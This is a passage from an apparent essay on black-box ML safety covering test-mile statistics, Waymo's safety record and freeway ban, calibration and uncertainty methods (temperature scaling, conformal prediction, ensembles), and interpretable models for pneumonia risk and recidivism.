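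Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) disputes both the existence and the importance of a black box problem. She argues that words such as "interpretable" and "explicable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so they are of little use in solving the problems that led people to demand interpretability. Those problems are usually about something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and users can often deal with them directly. To check whether the Indian solar loan model penalised certain castes, for instance, an auditor could have changed the surnames on the application forms and compared the decisions.

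The charge of vagueness is weaker against a defined property, such as Lipton's requirement that a person can work through the whole calculation. Krishnan's point about ends is harder to answer, but it applies only to ends that somebody can name. Only an auditor who already suspected a problem with surnames would think of the surname test, and Doshi-Velez and Kim want interpretability precisely for the failures that nobody has thought to test for.

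### How many trials rule out how much danger

Even a failure that is on the list may be too rare for testing to rule out. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent of one another. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, testers need a clean run so long that a system with rate p would manage it only 5% of the time:

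(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. That leaves a simple rule:

n ≈ 3 / p

A hospital could feasibly run a trial to show that a diagnostic model makes a certain dangerous error in fewer than one patient in 1,000. The model would need to be tested on about 3,000 patients without making that error.

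Road deaths are much rarer. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, uses the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the formula gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

No real fleet will avoid deaths forever, so Kalra and Paddock also ask how far cars must drive to estimate their failure rate to within 20%. This takes about 96 failures, because (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96, where 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. The figures for deaths below are theirs, and the others follow from their formulas and crash rates.

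| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one, to show a rate no higher | Miles to estimate such a rate within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |

Good systems can also fail a test that allows no deaths. A car with half the human death rate would cause 1.5 deaths on average in 275 million miles, and would have only a 22% chance of causing none. After one death, its makers would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

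Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot establish the safety of self-driving cars by test-driving alone before selling them. Their calculations do not rule out establishing it afterwards, using data from trips with paying passengers.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. By the company's own analysis, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have had (roughly 183 instead of about 1,024), and 95% fewer that seriously injured or killed someone (three instead of about 58).

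The comparison is more careful than simply dividing crashes by miles. Waymo takes the human crash rate from police reports and traffic counts in the places where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts its own crashes regardless of fault. Police never hear of many minor injuries, so Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported.

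That last adjustment favours Waymo. Without it, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, but Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still about 74% lower. For crashes in which an airbag went off, Waymo makes no such adjustment and finds 82% fewer. Other differences are harder to adjust for. Driving late at night is more dangerous, but traffic counts do not break down human mileage by time of day. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo's cars can request advice from a remote employee in unusual situations, so their record reflects the performance of the cars and those employees together.

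Researchers outside the company have reached a similar conclusion from less data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurer-funded American institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles and finds 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than with human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The abstract of the underlying study, *Rise of the machines*, limits the results to the vehicles studied.

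Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is close to RAND's 275 million, but it does not amount to a run without deaths. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance at the national rate, but that rate is a poor comparison because it includes freeways and country roads. The evidence on injuries is about as good as a supporter of testing could ask for on ordinary streets in these cities, and collecting it did not require interpreting a network.

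### Freeways, new software and shared errors

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to drive past highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had involved no collisions or injuries. It also paused freeway driving in its other markets, but kept operating as normal on California's surface streets.

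These events do not contradict the crash statistics, because the statistics leave out both freeways and incidents without a crash. A long safe record bounds the average failure rate over the conditions in which the cars drove. If some condition accounts for a share s of the miles, a clean run of n miles bounds the failure rate in that condition only at about

3 / (s × n)

If a condition is present in one of every 1,000 miles, a run of 275 million miles without failures includes only 275,000 miles under that condition. The upper bound on the failure rate under that condition is then about 1.1 per 100,000 miles, 1,000 times higher than the bound on the average rate. The run provides no bound for a condition that never occurred during it.

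The formula also assumes that the system stays the same. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, as studies of older safety technologies have done, because each release alone would have too little data. Strictly, though, failure-free miles driven by last year's software are evidence only about that software. At an illustrative five million miles a week, a new release would need more than a year to complete RAND's 275 million miles, and Waymo would probably have replaced it by then. Waymo therefore relies on a separate process to approve each release, with its own tests and acceptance criteria. The road record supports that process indirectly, by showing that the releases it approved in the past did well on average.

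Independence is the assumption least consistent with the construction closure. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, the driver behind may well read it correctly, but cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same place, as three did on 5 November. Such a fault can go undetected for hundreds of millions of miles and then appear in many cars at once when the conditions that trigger it become common. The number of miles driven overstates the evidence against such a fault, because repeated trips down the same street are not independent tests of how the software handles something new.

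This failure had also happened before November. Waymo cars had entered construction zones on 18 May, and the later incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions", a department spokesman said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026). Presumably the company tested its correction before it let the cars back onto freeways, and the tests included nothing close enough to the closure on Route 101.

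The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates that it has fixed the problem. By the rule of three, Waymo would need to test its cars on about 3,000 varied closures, without their entering any, to show that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. It could run that many tests in simulation, but the result would hold for real roads only as far as the simulated cones, signs and workers resemble real ones.

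## The view that networks should report their own uncertainty

On this view, a black box is tolerable as long as its stated confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong. People do not need to know how the network works if they can check that confidence against outcomes and have a plan for cases where it is low. Guo and colleagues give two examples of such plans. A car that is unsure whether something blocks the road should rely more on its other sensors for braking, and a diagnostic network that is unsure should hand the patient to a doctor. Similarly, if the software in Waymo's cars had flagged the closure on Route 101 as unlike its training data, the cars could have stopped and asked a remote employee for help, even though nobody had tested them on such a closure.

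### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

Softmax already supplies such a number, and for a while it seemed good enough. In 2005 Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities when there were two possible answers. Guo and colleagues were surprised to find that the larger networks of 2017 did not. They tested two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. A five-layer network based on a 1998 design had an expected calibration error of 4.85%. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy, and its calibration error was 16.53%.

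"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" suggests that the design changes that made networks more accurate may also have made them overconfident. Calibration error grew with depth and width. It also grew with batch normalisation, which keeps a network's activations on a steady scale during training, and with a weaker penalty on large weights (weight decay). The paper does not claim that any of these changes causes overconfidence, but it does suggest how overconfidence arises. Once a network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 90% to 99% cuts the loss on that example from 0.105 to 0.010. Late in one training run, the error rate on new pictures fell from 29% to 27%, but the loss on them rose because the network's probabilities had become less accurate.

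Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by the same positive number T before applying softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(zₘ / T))

A temperature above 1 lowers the network's confidence. Take a photograph with scores of 6 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for toad:

| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Toad |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| T = 3 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

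The answer is "cat" at both temperatures, and would be at any other, because every step preserves the order of the scores: dividing them by a positive number, taking exponentials, and dividing the results by their sum. Only the ratios between the probabilities change. The ratio of cat to dog is exp((6 − 3) / T), which falls from 20 to 2.7 as T rises from 1 to 3. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear correction to the scores that never changes a network's answers.

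Developers choose the T that gives the lowest average loss on labelled examples held back from training. This takes a fraction of a second. It may seem odd that the loss that made the network overconfident can also cure it, but a single adjustable number leaves little room for overfitting. Matrix scaling, a more flexible correction, replaces T with a whole table of weights. On CIFAR-100 it has 10,100 numbers to fit and only 5,000 held-back pictures to fit them to. The calibration errors that Guo and colleagues measured show the difference:

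| Network and data | Before | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 layers, CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 25.49% |
| 5 layers, CIFAR-100 | 4.85% | 2.02% | 13.24% |
| 50 layers, 200 bird species | 9.19% | 1.85% | 21.13% |
| 152 layers, 1,000 kinds of object | 5.48% | 1.86% | did not converge |
| 3 layers, Reuters news articles | 0.85% | 0.91% | 1.58% |

Temperature scaling assumes that the held-back examples come from the same distribution as the cases in use. It also applies the same correction to every case. With two possible answers, it cannot change how cases rank by confidence, so a wrong answer that had higher confidence than a right one still has higher confidence afterwards.

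Temperature scaling can also make overconfidence worse. Mattei and Loureiro show that if a network makes no mistakes on the held-back examples, the best temperature is zero, which drives every confidence to 100%. The classifier that calls orange things basketballs could make no mistakes on held-back pictures from its own collection. Temperature scaling would then raise its confidence that a pumpkin is a basketball from 98% to nearly 100%. A simple safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1, but that would still leave its confidence at 98%.

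### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Temperature scaling usually improves calibration, but it isn't guaranteed to. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, uses the same kind of held-back data but outputs a set of answers instead of one. It guarantees that the set will contain the correct answer at a rate the developer chooses in advance, such as 90% of the time.

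The calibration step begins with n labelled examples that the network did not train on. For each one, the developer computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. A high score means that the network did badly. If the permitted miss rate is α, the developer sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one in position

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

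as the threshold q. For a new input, the set contains every answer whose probability is at least 1 − q.

With 19 calibration pictures and α = 0.1, k is 18. If the 18th score is 0.85, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 15%. A photograph with 67% for cat, 24% for dog and 9% for toad gets the set "cat or dog", and one with 95% for cat gets "cat" alone. A photograph of a squashed insect with about a third for each answer gets all three, which is a good reason to pass the photograph to a person.

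The guarantee is

P(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α

and the proof needs only a ranking. Add the new picture's own score to the 19 calibration scores. If the new picture is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every order of the 20 pictures is equally probable, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. It takes one of the first 18 places 90% of the time, and whenever it does, the set contains the correct answer. Nothing in this argument depends on the network being good. A bad network merely produces larger sets, and for a useless one the set may contain nearly every answer each time.

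The 90% is an average over cases. Suppose a hospital has 900 ordinary patients, whose sets contain the right diagnosis 95% of the time, and 100 patients with unusual conditions, whose sets contain it 45% of the time. Then 855 + 45 = 900 of the 1,000 sets contain the right diagnosis, so the guarantee holds even though most of the unusual patients' sets miss it. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in general, no method can guarantee such coverage for every input without assumptions about the data or uselessly large sets.

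The guarantee also does not extend to the cases the system handles alone. If 500 of the 1,000 patients get a set with a single diagnosis, and all 100 misses are among them, a fifth of the diagnoses that no doctor checks are wrong.

The 90% coverage guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. The true coverage for a given set typically differs from 90% by about 6.5 percentage points with 19 examples, and by about 0.9 with 999. Most of the effort goes into obtaining the labelled examples, since the computation is trivial.

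Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail where safety is at stake. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but data from a Boston winter are not exchangeable with data from the San Francisco streets where a developer calibrated a car. Once the data shift, the new score may tend to rank near the top of the calibration scores, and 90% coverage is no longer guaranteed.

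### Averaging over many networks

Both methods correct the output of a single network. But training could have ended at many other weight settings that fit the data about as well, and some might give the pumpkin a different label. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions from these settings instead of picking one.

The developer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights w chosen before seeing any data, such as a bell curve around zero for each weight. Bayes' rule then gives more probability to weights that make the training data D likely:

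p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) × p(w)

To predict the answer y for an input x, the method averages the predictions of all possible weights according to these probabilities:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The idea dates from the early 1990s, when LeCun co-wrote one of the first papers on it. Yoshua Bengio's recent proposal for safe AI also builds on this idea.

Averaging helps only if the candidate models disagree about cases beyond the range of the data. In the earlier example, a simple curve gave an employee who had gone 17 years without a promotion a 99.8% probability of resigning. Suppose that three versions of the curve, with slopes of 0.3, 0.5 (the original) and 0.7, fit the data about equally well. They give this employee probabilities of 97.3%, 99.8% and 99.98%. The average is 99%, so still no person checks the case. Now suppose that the developer also allowed curves that fall after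 ten years, and that one of these gets half of the probability and puts this employee at 5%. The average drops to about 52%. The data stop at ten years, so they cannot be used to choose between the two shapes, and the result depends on which curves the developer allowed and how probable the prior made them.

The method's other difficulty is that nobody can compute the integral for a network with millions of weights, so developers sample a few settings of the weights and average their predictions. The Laplace approximation, for example, trains one network in the usual way and then draws weights from a bell curve centered on the trained ones. It ignores quite different settings that might fit the data equally well.

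In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed an approximation that takes less computation and is based on dropout, a common training technique. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, which makes the network less dependent on any one of them. Developers normally switch all units back on when they put the network to use. Gal and Ghahramani left dropout running, put the same input through the network many times, and treated each pass as a sample from the distribution over weights. The average of the passes is the prediction, and their spread indicates how uncertain it is. A network trained with dropout needs no further training, but 50 passes take 50 times the computation of one, which matters in a moving car. The method also assumes that switching units off imitates the uncertainty about the weights that remains after training. The spread also depends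 on the share of units switched off, which the developer chooses.

Deep ensembles, which Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues described in 2017, do not use a prior. Developers train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and average their probabilities. They hope the networks will agree where the data determine the answer and disagree elsewhere. The method is simple, but it multiplies the computation needed for both training and use by the number of networks. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) report in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that developers usually train five to ten networks for this reason. Such a small sample can easily miss an unusual but plausible model.

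### Separating chance from ignorance

The spread among sampled networks can also help separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. In 2017 Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal proposed a way to estimate both in computer vision.

Their network outputs two numbers for a quantity such as distance: a best estimate μ and a variance σ², which measures how far off the estimate is likely to be. Nobody labels the training images with variances. The network learns them from its loss, which for a true distance y is, apart from a constant,

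(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

If the estimate is off by 4 metres, a variance of 1 gives a loss of 8, and a variance of 16 gives about 1.9. If the estimate is perfect, the losses are 0 and about 1.4. Training therefore pushes the variance up for the kinds of image the network tends to get wrong, and down for the others. This variance is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and the loss assumes that errors follow a bell curve.

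The epistemic part comes from running the network several times with dropout. Suppose that three passes estimate the distance at 48, 50 and 52 metres, each with a variance of 4. The average variance is 4, the variance of the three estimates is about 2.7, and the total is their sum:

total variance = average of σ² + variance of μ

The total of 6.7 corresponds to a typical error of about 2.6 metres.

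For a choice among fixed answers, the usual measure is entropy, which is zero when one answer is certain and greatest when all are equally probable:

H(p) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₘ log₂ pₘ)

With two answers it runs from 0 to 1 bit. The total uncertainty of an ensemble is the entropy of its average prediction. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of its members' predictions, and the epistemic part is the remainder:

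epistemic = H(average prediction) − average of H(each member's prediction)

Take two ensembles of four networks, each predicting whether a patient has a disease:

| Members' probabilities | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Two ensembles can both average a prediction of 50%. In the first, every member predicts 50%, so the members agree. In the second, half the members predict 0% and the other half predict 100%, so learning which half is right would remove all the uncertainty.

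Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, object to averaging the predictions of an ensemble's members, because the average hides whether the members agree. They keep the lowest and highest probability any member gives each answer. The system commits to an answer only if its lowest probability exceeds the highest probability of every rival. If the members put cat between 60% and 80% and dog between 10% and 30%, the answer is "cat". If one member gives cat 40% and another gives dog 45%, the answer is "cat or dog". The rule needs no threshold, but adding a member can widen the ranges and never narrows them, so larger ensembles commit less often.

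### Whether the split isolates ignorance

The split is useful for safety only if the epistemic part is high when a model has little information. Wimmer and colleagues point out that the entropy formula fails this test even for a coin toss. If a model treats every possible bias of the coin as equally plausible, the formula gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. If the model instead assigns equal probability to a two-headed and a two-tailed coin, epistemic uncertainty rises to the maximum of 1 bit, even though the model has ruled out every other bias. The researchers conclude that the formula measures conflict among hypotheses, not ignorance.

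One toss reveals which of the two trick coins was tossed, but reveals little about the bias of an unknown coin, so the formula correctly measures how much the next observation would teach. It is therefore useful for deciding what to measure next, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to trust a model. A rule that handed over cases with more than half a bit of epistemic uncertainty would not hand over the unknown coin, even though the model has no information about its bias. A rule based on total uncertainty would, because the total is 1 bit for both coins.

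Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that researchers disagree about what a network's reported uncertainty should measure. If a coin is known to land either always heads or always tails, researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement among plausible models call it maximal, while those who count the plausible models call it close to minimal, because only two are left. Researchers also disagree about aleatoric uncertainty. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, the misfit remains however much data they collect. Some researchers therefore count it as aleatoric, but others do not, because a better choice of model would remove it.

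*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) makes the most precise criticism. It proves that the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with the standard definition, which is the uncertainty that more training data would remove. Young's counterexample is abstract, but an invented drug example has the same structure. Suppose a drug helps half of all adults, purely at random, and all the training records describe adults. In children, the drug either always works or never works, with equal probability, and nothing about adults indicates which.

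The best possible model gives a probability of 50% for a child. By the entropy formula, this is 1 bit of purely epistemic uncertainty, since anyone who knew how the drug acts in children would have none. But a million more adult records would leave it at 1 bit, so it is not epistemic by the definition, even though treating one child would remove it completely. Young proposes dividing epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind would remove and a part that only data from elsewhere would remove. The second part, which matters most for safety, is the uncertainty in Varshney and Alemzadeh's empty regions.

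A defender can reply that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data, not necessarily by more data of the same kind. Young agrees that most researchers would say this, but answers that their systems follow the literal definition. For instance, a program may respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the same source. The reply successfully defends the concept, but the objection still applies to those systems.

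Young also questions what disagreement within an ensemble measures. He trained groups of eight small networks on many simulated problems like the drug problem, with some noise added. The true epistemic uncertainty was about 0.53 bits throughout training, but the ensembles' estimate fell from 0.33 bits early on to 0.0005 bits at the end. Each network had learned the best answer, 50%, so all eight agreed, and the formula counted their shared epistemic uncertainty as chance.

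When developers train an ensemble on a single dataset, the uncertainty estimate can go wrong in another way. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is always zero in the training data. Then w₂ has no effect on the loss, so training never changes it. For an input with x₂ = 1, the members' predictions will differ by about the typical size of the starting weights, whether that is 0.1 or 1. The members rightly disagree about inputs that the data didn't cover, but the amount of disagreement depends on a starting scale that the developer chose for other reasons. Young derives the general formula for linear models, which matched the spread of 256 trained models with a median error of 1.9%. Real deep ensembles fall somewhere between his two cases, so neither result shows how large the error is in practice.

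Even apart from these problems, it may be impossible to estimate the two parts separately. A model that has learned little also cannot reliably estimate how noisy the data are. When Wimmer and colleagues trained networks on increasing shares of an image collection, the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty should have risen towards its true value. In three of four experiments it started high and fell, as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty would. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a benchmark in which the rank correlation between the two estimates ranged from 0.8 to 0.999 across many methods, where 1 means that both rank the cases identically.

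Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, argue that something is missing from both parts. They prove that disagreement in an ensemble of M networks can add at most log M to the total, or 2.3 bits for five networks. This limit is not very important, because it cannot bind unless there are more possible answers than networks. Their other objection is more serious. If all the networks extrapolate in the same wrong direction, they agree, and both parts of the uncertainty are low. They therefore want a third quantity, the probability of the input itself:

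p(x, y | D) = p(x | D) × p(y | x, D)

The first factor would be small for the pumpkin or the employee in Australia, whatever the networks' outputs were. This is close to Varshney and Alemzadeh's advice to examine rare combinations of input variables. It also faces the same obstacle, because nobody can estimate the probability of a photograph well, as Aldomà and colleagues concede.

### Replies and replacements

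Some researchers defend the split. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) quotes Yusuf Sale and colleagues, who blame the alleged failures on particular mathematical frameworks rather than on the distinction itself. The unknown coin fits that explanation, because another formula could score it correctly. *JUCAL* (2026) keeps the two parts and calibrates them jointly. Even Kirchhof and colleagues find the terms useful for conveying a method's rough purpose and for choosing what data to collect, as long as authors define them.

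*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing the split with a calculation based on a decision. Uncertainty is the expected loss from the best available action, according to the model's own probabilities, and the reducible part is how much some specified new data would lower that loss. In the example of the car at the intersection, a 2% chance of a turn made braking the best action, with a loss of 1. A sensor that detected with certainty whether the vehicle will turn would let the car brake only 2% of the time, for an average loss of 0.02. The uncertainty is therefore 1, and this sensor would remove 0.98 of it. The calculation avoids the dispute over words because anyone using it has to specify both the decision and the new data. But it still relies on the model's own 2% estimate, so an error in that estimate would make the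 result wrong too.

Alamri and colleagues make this dependence explicit by deriving several of the rival measures from a single expression with three terms: the average entropy of the predictions, the disagreement among them, and the gap between the predicted and true probabilities. A system can compute the first two from its own outputs, but it cannot report the third because the true probabilities are generally unknown. Developers therefore still have to compare its confidence with outcomes, under conditions close to those in which it will be used.

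For abstention, Kirchhof and colleagues suggest starting from the task instead of the labels. They point to methods that first check whether an input is too far from the training data, then check the softmax probabilities, and abstain if either check fails. An engineer can test whether such a method abstains on the right cases without deciding which check measures epistemic uncertainty.

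## The view that high-stakes decisions need models people can read

Comparing a model's confidence with recorded outcomes reveals an error only if the error affects those outcomes. Rich Caruana, LeCun's opponent in the 2017 debate, had seen a case where it did not. In the 1990s he helped train a neural network that predicted pneumonia deaths very accurately. His team decided not to use it because a simpler model trained on the same data had learned the false rule that asthma protects patients, and the network might have learned it too. Caruana and Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argue that when a mistake could take away someone's life or liberty, people should use an inherently interpretable model, so that someone can check its actual decision rule before anyone relies on it.

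### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to estimate each patient's risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. The researchers compared models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing would score 0.5. On one dataset, the best neural network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the input variables into a probability, scored 0.77.

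Another program in the project learned if-then rules, which were less accurate but easy to read. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but when the team asked them about the rule, they thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatics with pneumonia, often straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that asthmatics probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. Fast, aggressive treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients. If a hospital had sent asthmatics home because of their low death rate, they would have lost the treatment that kept it low.

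Checking accuracy and calibration on held-back records would not have exposed the rule, because those patients had received the same care.

The team assumed that the neural network had learned the rule too. They knew ways to fix this, such as retraining the network without asthmatics, but they could not tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive extra care and so look safe to send home. The team went ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern but let them change the weight on asthma by hand. Where the gap in AUC was 0.09, this choice meant accepting that more patients would be misjudged, to avoid harms that nobody had yet identified.

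### An additive model that doctors can edit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to another of the project's datasets with a method that largely removed this cost. The data cover 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died, and 46 input variables. A generalised additive model learns a separate curve for each variable and adds up the scores:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

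Here p is the risk of death, β₀ is a baseline, and fⱼ(xⱼ) is the score that curve j gives to the patient's value of variable j. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. If the curves can bend, the risk can stay flat until age 50 and then climb. Separate curves cannot show that cancer raises the risk most in the youngest patients, so the full model adds terms for pairs of variables, which a person can view as heat maps. The model uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which, with the single-variable curves, makes 56 graphs.

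In this example, an 86-year-old asthmatic has a temperature above 41.5°C, and all other terms are zero. The asthma scores below are invented, and the others are approximate values from the paper.

| Term | As learned | Asthma term deleted | Asthma term redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Temperature above 41.5°C | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
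| Asthma | −0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Total | −1.15 | −0.85 | −0.55 |
| Risk of death, 1 / (1 + exp(−total)) | 24% | 30% | 37% |

Anyone can see from the asthma graph that the score is negative, and a doctor can delete or redraw the graph without changing the rest of the model. The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, presumably for the same reason. The rule-learning program had missed both patterns.

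But the records contain few asthmatics who went without prompt treatment, so anyone editing the asthma score has to rely on medical judgement. Deleting the term would only make the model treat asthma as harmless. Caruana also advises against leaving such variables out of the data, presumably because related variables, such as wheezing, would pick up part of the same pattern. He notes that the original rule would be correct for an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care. Whether the rule is an error depends on what the model is for, which is a good reason to have someone who knows that purpose read the model.

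The additive model with pairs had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for boosted trees, a less readable method that combines many decision trees. According to the paper, the old neural network's AUC was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's on these data, so the additive model roughly matched the network.

In a second study, on patients returning to hospital within 30 days, the model again matched boosted trees but needed more than 4,000 terms. Nobody can remember 4,000 graphs, so Caruana and colleagues suggest showing doctors the terms that matter most for each patient. This makes individual predictions readable, but a dangerous curve could easily go unnoticed among thousands.

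### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against keeping a black box and explaining it with a second model. Like Varshney and Alemzadeh, she objects that a second model that imitates the first imperfectly is wrong in some cases, and the user doesn't know which. If it imitated the first perfectly, the first would be unnecessary.

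Even when a simple model imitates another model's outputs correctly, it can compute them differently. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, and alleged that the tool depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might use only variables correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. She adds that anyone looking for a fault must now check two models instead of one.

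Rudin's other objections concern how people use such tools. COMPAS requires more than 130 entries, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. The score also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and she suspects that many do not know it is missing.

As a replacement she offers a list of three rules. Predict an arrest within two years if the person is

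- male and aged 18 to 20, or
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

Otherwise predict no arrest. On records from Broward County, Florida, this list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS found it by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, a rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but it took less than a minute on these data.

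The comparison is weaker evidence against neural networks than it may seem. By Rudin's own account, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and it would be interpretable if its owner published it, so its opacity is intentional in Burrell's sense. The result shows that a secret formula with over 130 entries was no better than three public rules, but not how either would compare with a deep network.

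### Whether readability costs accuracy

Rudin has better evidence for her claim that accuracy and readability need not conflict. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved the predictions significantly. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring contest asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. A readable additive model performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

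These cases involve tables of meaningful variables, and Rudin limits her general claim mainly to such data. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, goes further and doubts that a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box. The evidence for tables is strong, but these comparisons date from 2019 or earlier, and newer networks may be more accurate than interpretable models. Rudin suggests requiring a company that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which would help to settle the question case by case.

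She also offers a reason to expect readable models in many fields. The Rashomon set, whose name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one:

Rashomon set = { f : error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε }

where ε is the loss of accuracy that the user will accept. Limited data usually cannot single out one model, so this set may be large and varied. Rudin argues that a large, varied set probably includes functions that a simpler one can approximate closely, and that the simpler function then belongs to the set too. She points out that very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data, which is what one would expect if the set were large.

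When many models have nearly the same accuracy, it is worth searching for a readable one, but there may not be one, because the set can contain billions of networks and no short rule. The argument is most plausible where chance plays a large part in the outcome. Whether someone is arrested within two years, for example, depends on much that no record contains, so even the best model makes many errors and a rough rule can be almost as accurate. The argument is weaker for tasks like recognizing a truck in a photograph, which involve little chance. The best networks are nearly always right, and a short rule about pixels would be far less accurate.

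Models with similar test accuracy can still disagree about new cases, and reading their rules might give people a reason to prefer one of them.

### Readable models that mislead

Alex John London's objection that people mistake readable associations for causes applies to the pneumonia graphs. The risk jumps at about age 67 and again at about 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and a change of insurance. The second might reflect doctors treating the very old differently, or it might be an accident of the data. Caruana and colleagues also warn that adding or removing a correlated variable and retraining the model would change some of the remaining graphs.

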